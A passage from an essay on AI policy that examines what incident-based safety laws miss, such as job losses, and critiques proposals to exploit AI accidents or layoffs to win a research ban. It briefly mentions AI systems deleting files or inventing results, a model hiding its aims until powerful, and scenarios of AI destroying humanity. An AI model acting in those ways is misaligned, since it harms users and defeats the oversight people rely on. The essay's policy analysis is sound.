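None of these powers would make a model aligned. Toner writes that the best engineers still do not know how to prevent such incidents. Inspectors who found a misaligned model would therefore need authority to stop the company from using it until someone worked out how to fix it.

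### What would the law leave out?

Displaced workers are the biggest omission. Lost jobs do not count as a critical safety incident under the California, New York or Illinois laws. If software replaces an accountant and works exactly as the employer asked, the developer has nothing to report and an investigator would find no fault. Strict liability would not help the accountant either, because there was no accident to sue over.

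A safety law might even speed up job losses. Employers hesitate to hand work to a system that deletes files or invents results, so a law that made AI more reliable would remove one reason to keep human workers. Strict limits on development could slow job losses, but regulators who imposed them for safety reasons would have no reason to keep the limits once the models seemed safe, even if millions of people were about to lose their jobs.

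Incident-driven law would also tend to miss harms that build up without a sudden event, of which gradual disempowerment is the most serious example.

Safety testing could still help workers indirectly. Regular tests of companies' best internal models could show officials what work AI would soon be able to do, perhaps months before employers could buy those models. A labour department could use the results to plan benefits and training. However, Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict how officials can share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, so the labour department might never see the results.

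## Should campaigners use job losses or accidents to win limits on AI?

In two papers in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, philosophers discuss how campaigners could use harm from AI to win a ban on the most dangerous research. One paper proposes using accidents and the other job losses. Both raise the question of whether campaigners should sometimes do less to prevent the harm.

### The case for using accidents

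*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments could ban research that would make it so powerful. If extremely powerful systems appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

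A ban is hard to achieve because people don't agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, companies and governments expect to gain a lot from AI, and anyone who stops may fall behind a rival. An accident could convince people of the danger. It could also help rivals agree on a ban by drawing their attention to the capability that caused it.

Preventing accidents may therefore make a later catastrophe more likely. The philosophers imagine that in 2030, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing happens, nobody restricts AI research. By 2040, companies have built a system that can get past the old safeguards, and it destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time.

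They don't conclude that people should stop preventing accidents, because preventing one avoids its direct harm and may barely change the chance of a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to win a ban after an accident or near miss. Campaigners would blame the whole industry rather than a few bad actors. They might also prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, because licensing is more likely to prevent accidents.

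The paper's method for estimating risk can show how large the hidden downside might be. It multiplies the four protections' chances of failing. The first column of the table uses one of the paper's examples, in which each protection has a 50 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. The other columns use invented numbers for the effect of safety work.

| | No change | Safety work makes a ban less likely | It also improves alignment |
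|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers work | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A ban works | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Alignment works | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Oversight works | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 6.25% | 7.5% | 6% |

In this example, safety work increases total risk only if it lowers the chances of a ban more than it improves alignment and oversight. Nobody has measured either effect.

### From layoffs to a ban

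Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that accidents will lead to a ban. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, and a near-catastrophe might come too late. A model that hid its aims until it was powerful enough to act on them would give no warning at all. They propose using the unrest from automation instead, in four steps:

1. AI replaces workers in many industries faster than they can find or train for other jobs. Some give up on retraining because they expect AI to take the next job too.
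2. The losses make people angry, as they did the Luddites.
3. Unions and economic justice groups organise against AI, along with small businesses and employers that stand to lose money. They cooperate across borders because workers in other countries face or expect the same losses.
4. Governments agree on an international ban on frontier research and enforce it. The movement's aim is to save jobs, but the ban also keeps AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.

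The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, some workers move to new industries, politicians offer small concessions, and people who lose out may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that, in the short run, campaigners might have reason to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on AI use and a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. By this reasoning, campaigners should oppose Senator Wyden's longer unemployment benefits and Representative Casar's AI tax.

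Trade history gives this conclusion some support, since the 2018 tariffs came after Trade Adjustment Assistance had helped few of the workers hurt by Chinese competition. But the dockworkers who won limits on machines still had their jobs and won by threatening to strike. Unemployed people can't strike, so making unemployment more painful could leave workers angrier but with less bargaining power.

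### Is it wrong to let the harm happen?

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is "ethically dubious" but think it is better than allowing accidents. Society generally lets companies replace workers with machines if they follow basic procedures such as giving notice, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

This defence is weak because an employer who automates wants cheaper production and would lose nothing if the displaced workers found better jobs the next day. A campaigner who opposes unemployment benefits to keep workers angry needs those workers to suffer for the plan to succeed. The long-run benefits of automation are also a poor excuse for someone who intends to stop the technology before most of those benefits arrive.

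Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to their critics that their proposal supports neither causing accidents nor allowing them in the morally relevant sense, which applies when someone knows they could prevent an accident and others would normally expect them to help. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier remark about licensing, because a campaigner who opposed licensing on the grounds that it prevents accidents would be choosing a policy that leads to more of them.

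### Would the unrest come in time?

Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that AI could become dangerous long before employers use it widely enough to cause a backlash. They reply that advanced models require enormous investment, which investors will stop providing unless companies can show that their products make money. They therefore think it plausible that rapid automation will come before models that threaten humanity.

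But investors can profit without mass layoffs, because a company can earn a lot from software that helps people do their existing jobs. The Hugging Face breach came nowhere near threatening humanity, so it doesn't refute the reply, but it shows that serious misbehaviour can appear before large job losses, in a model that no employer could buy.

AI-led research weakens the reply further, because a developer can use one model to help build the next without selling either. Investors may fund this if they expect the later model to be worth more.

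Job losses may also come too slowly to cause the shock the plan requires. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI to take over tasks gradually, so that jobs are "hollowed out before being eliminated". It recommends that Europe respond with social protection and training, the kind of measures Sterri and Skjelbred fear would prevent a movement from forming. But Leicht suggests in ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* that even a little unemployment from AI could upend national politics, especially if agents start to replace junior office workers. That could change who wins elections without leading to a ban on research.

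Accidents can give campaigners a case for limits earlier than job losses can, because an unreleased model can cause an accident long before any employer uses it. But campaigners can't know when an accident will happen or whether it will be the right size.

### Could workers win a worldwide ban?

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of concerns about labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry. Unrest has usually only delayed the technology. They mention a partial exception, New Jersey's continuing ban on drivers pumping their own petrol, which they attribute to worries about automation.

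An AI ban would also have to cover every country capable of frontier research. If unrest led Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China could carry on and gain an economic lead, which would tempt other countries to stay out of the ban. Unhappy American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. Faster automation might even make a ban harder to achieve, because AI gets harder to remove as businesses grow more dependent on it. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure how to weigh this effect against the extra public support that unrest might bring.

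Unions may not be ready to lead such a movement either. Damage Magazine quotes the labour writer Hamilton Nolan, who doubts that American unions have "really begun to reckon with" AI's threat to white-collar work.

Trust is another problem for the plan. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that it would be hard to lead workers against AI after doing nothing to protect their jobs. They suggest that some AI safety advocates speed up automation while others build a coalition with labour groups. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out, though union leaders can already read the proposal in the journal that published it.

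### What else could the unrest cause?

Sterri and Skjelbred list several ways mass unemployment could increase the danger. More skilled people might become willing to use AI to commit atrocities. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, who would be less likely to cooperate on an international ban. Rising tension between countries could also make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

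One response would be to slow automation. Sterri and Skjelbred think a coalition for this is unlikely to form before workers face a clear threat. They also warn that a ban on using AI would probably not stop research. Investors could keep funding more powerful models while working to weaken the ban, and once the ban ended, employers would suddenly adopt systems that had not been tested gradually in the real world. This is a good objection only to a law that restricts the use of AI without also limiting how developers build it.

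A ban won by workers could also stop research into making AI safe, because workers might fear that any progress on alignment would eventually lead to the systems that replace them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labour movements would learn to tell alignment research from research that makes models more capable. This could be difficult, since they also describe training with human feedback, a well-known alignment technique, as arguably crucial to making AI reliable enough to sell.

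### Joining two concerns honestly

Campaigners can use a harm politically without wanting it to happen. Megan Garcia campaigned for California's chatbot law after her son's death, and nobody could think she welcomed his death because it gave her an audience. Similarly, a safety group can support better unemployment benefits because displaced workers need them, and also ask the same legislators to limit dangerous models.

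Some people sincerely believe that the two concerns belong together. *Position* (2025), a paper addressed to AI researchers, argues that AI safety "cannot be divorced from labor market dynamics and economic justice". *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the political argument that whichever harm people worry about, its source is the power of the same few AI companies, so they have reason to oppose those companies together.

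One test of whether campaigners are pursuing two aims or just using workers is whether they would still support help for workers if it made a ban less likely. Another test is whether the campaign could survive if its allies read its private plans. A secret effort to speed up layoffs would fail both tests. Openly preparing for an accident while also trying to prevent one would pass the second.

### Everyday harms or extinction?

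Even an honest campaign has to decide what to talk about first, and warnings about extinction rarely attract many people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest against the AI race in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It also cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

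A randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored 14. The result supports starting with everyday harms, though job losses may not be the best choice.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that campaigners need to "take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and thinks the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. He sees job losses and surveillance as symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that a few executives and investors are gaining enormous power without restraint.

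Campaigners already have many complaints to build on. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) lists opposition to data centres, artists' protests over copyright and parents' campaigns for child safety in Britain.

Campaigners could also be open about the larger goal from the start. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another forum post, argues for making a pause in AI development a serious political option, even if governments end up choosing a different policy. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from shared values and speaking plainly, which campaigners can do without hiding their worries about catastrophe.

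Campaigners who stir up anger, whether about job losses or accidents, risk encouraging violence. In the Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But in April 2026, according to Transformer, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk from AI, and many social media users outside the AI safety community cheered the attack. Transformer suggests that a broad movement could turn such anger into political action.

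### The risks of a coalition

In an earlier essay, Leicht described the choice safety advocates would face once jobs dominated AI politics. Siding with threatened workers might win support for slowing AI down, but it would make officials who favour technology less willing to listen. Siding with the industry would expose advocates to any backlash against it. If they stayed neutral, they might find nobody willing to fight for their more expensive proposals.

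Workers may also settle for less than safety advocates want. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, reports that leaders of some of the largest American unions joined Senator Sanders in calling for a pause on AI until workers have adequate safety nets. If Congress provided generous benefits, it would meet that condition, and the pause could end without any developer having made its models safer. West Coast dockworkers made a similar trade in 1960, when they accepted mechanization in return for benefits.

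In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that more popular causes could take over a mass movement about AI safety. Useful safety rules change as the technology changes, but a movement needs simple demands that stay the same. It also needs visible victories, and a fall in the risk of extinction isn't visible. Supporters might celebrate a company's decision not to release a powerful model, even though the company could keep using it internally.

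Leicht also fears that organisers could discredit existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety groups had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured.

A hidden motive carries a similar risk. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht criticises policy groups that suddenly adopted Republican language after President Trump's re-election. He argues that officials can spot the change, and that the groups lose their reputation for neutral expertise and may also lose Democrats' trust. A safety group that started talking about jobs only when layoffs were in the news could expect similar distrust from unions.

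Leicht would prefer separate groups that each represent particular people, such as workers or artists, and work with safety advocates when their interests align. This would limit the damage if one group changed its demands, but it wouldn't stop unions from accepting benefits and leaving. Partners could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start on a rule for developers that none of them would give up, such as tests before internal deployment. Unions would need their own reasons to want that rule, and safety groups would have to keep supporting the unions' demands after winning it.
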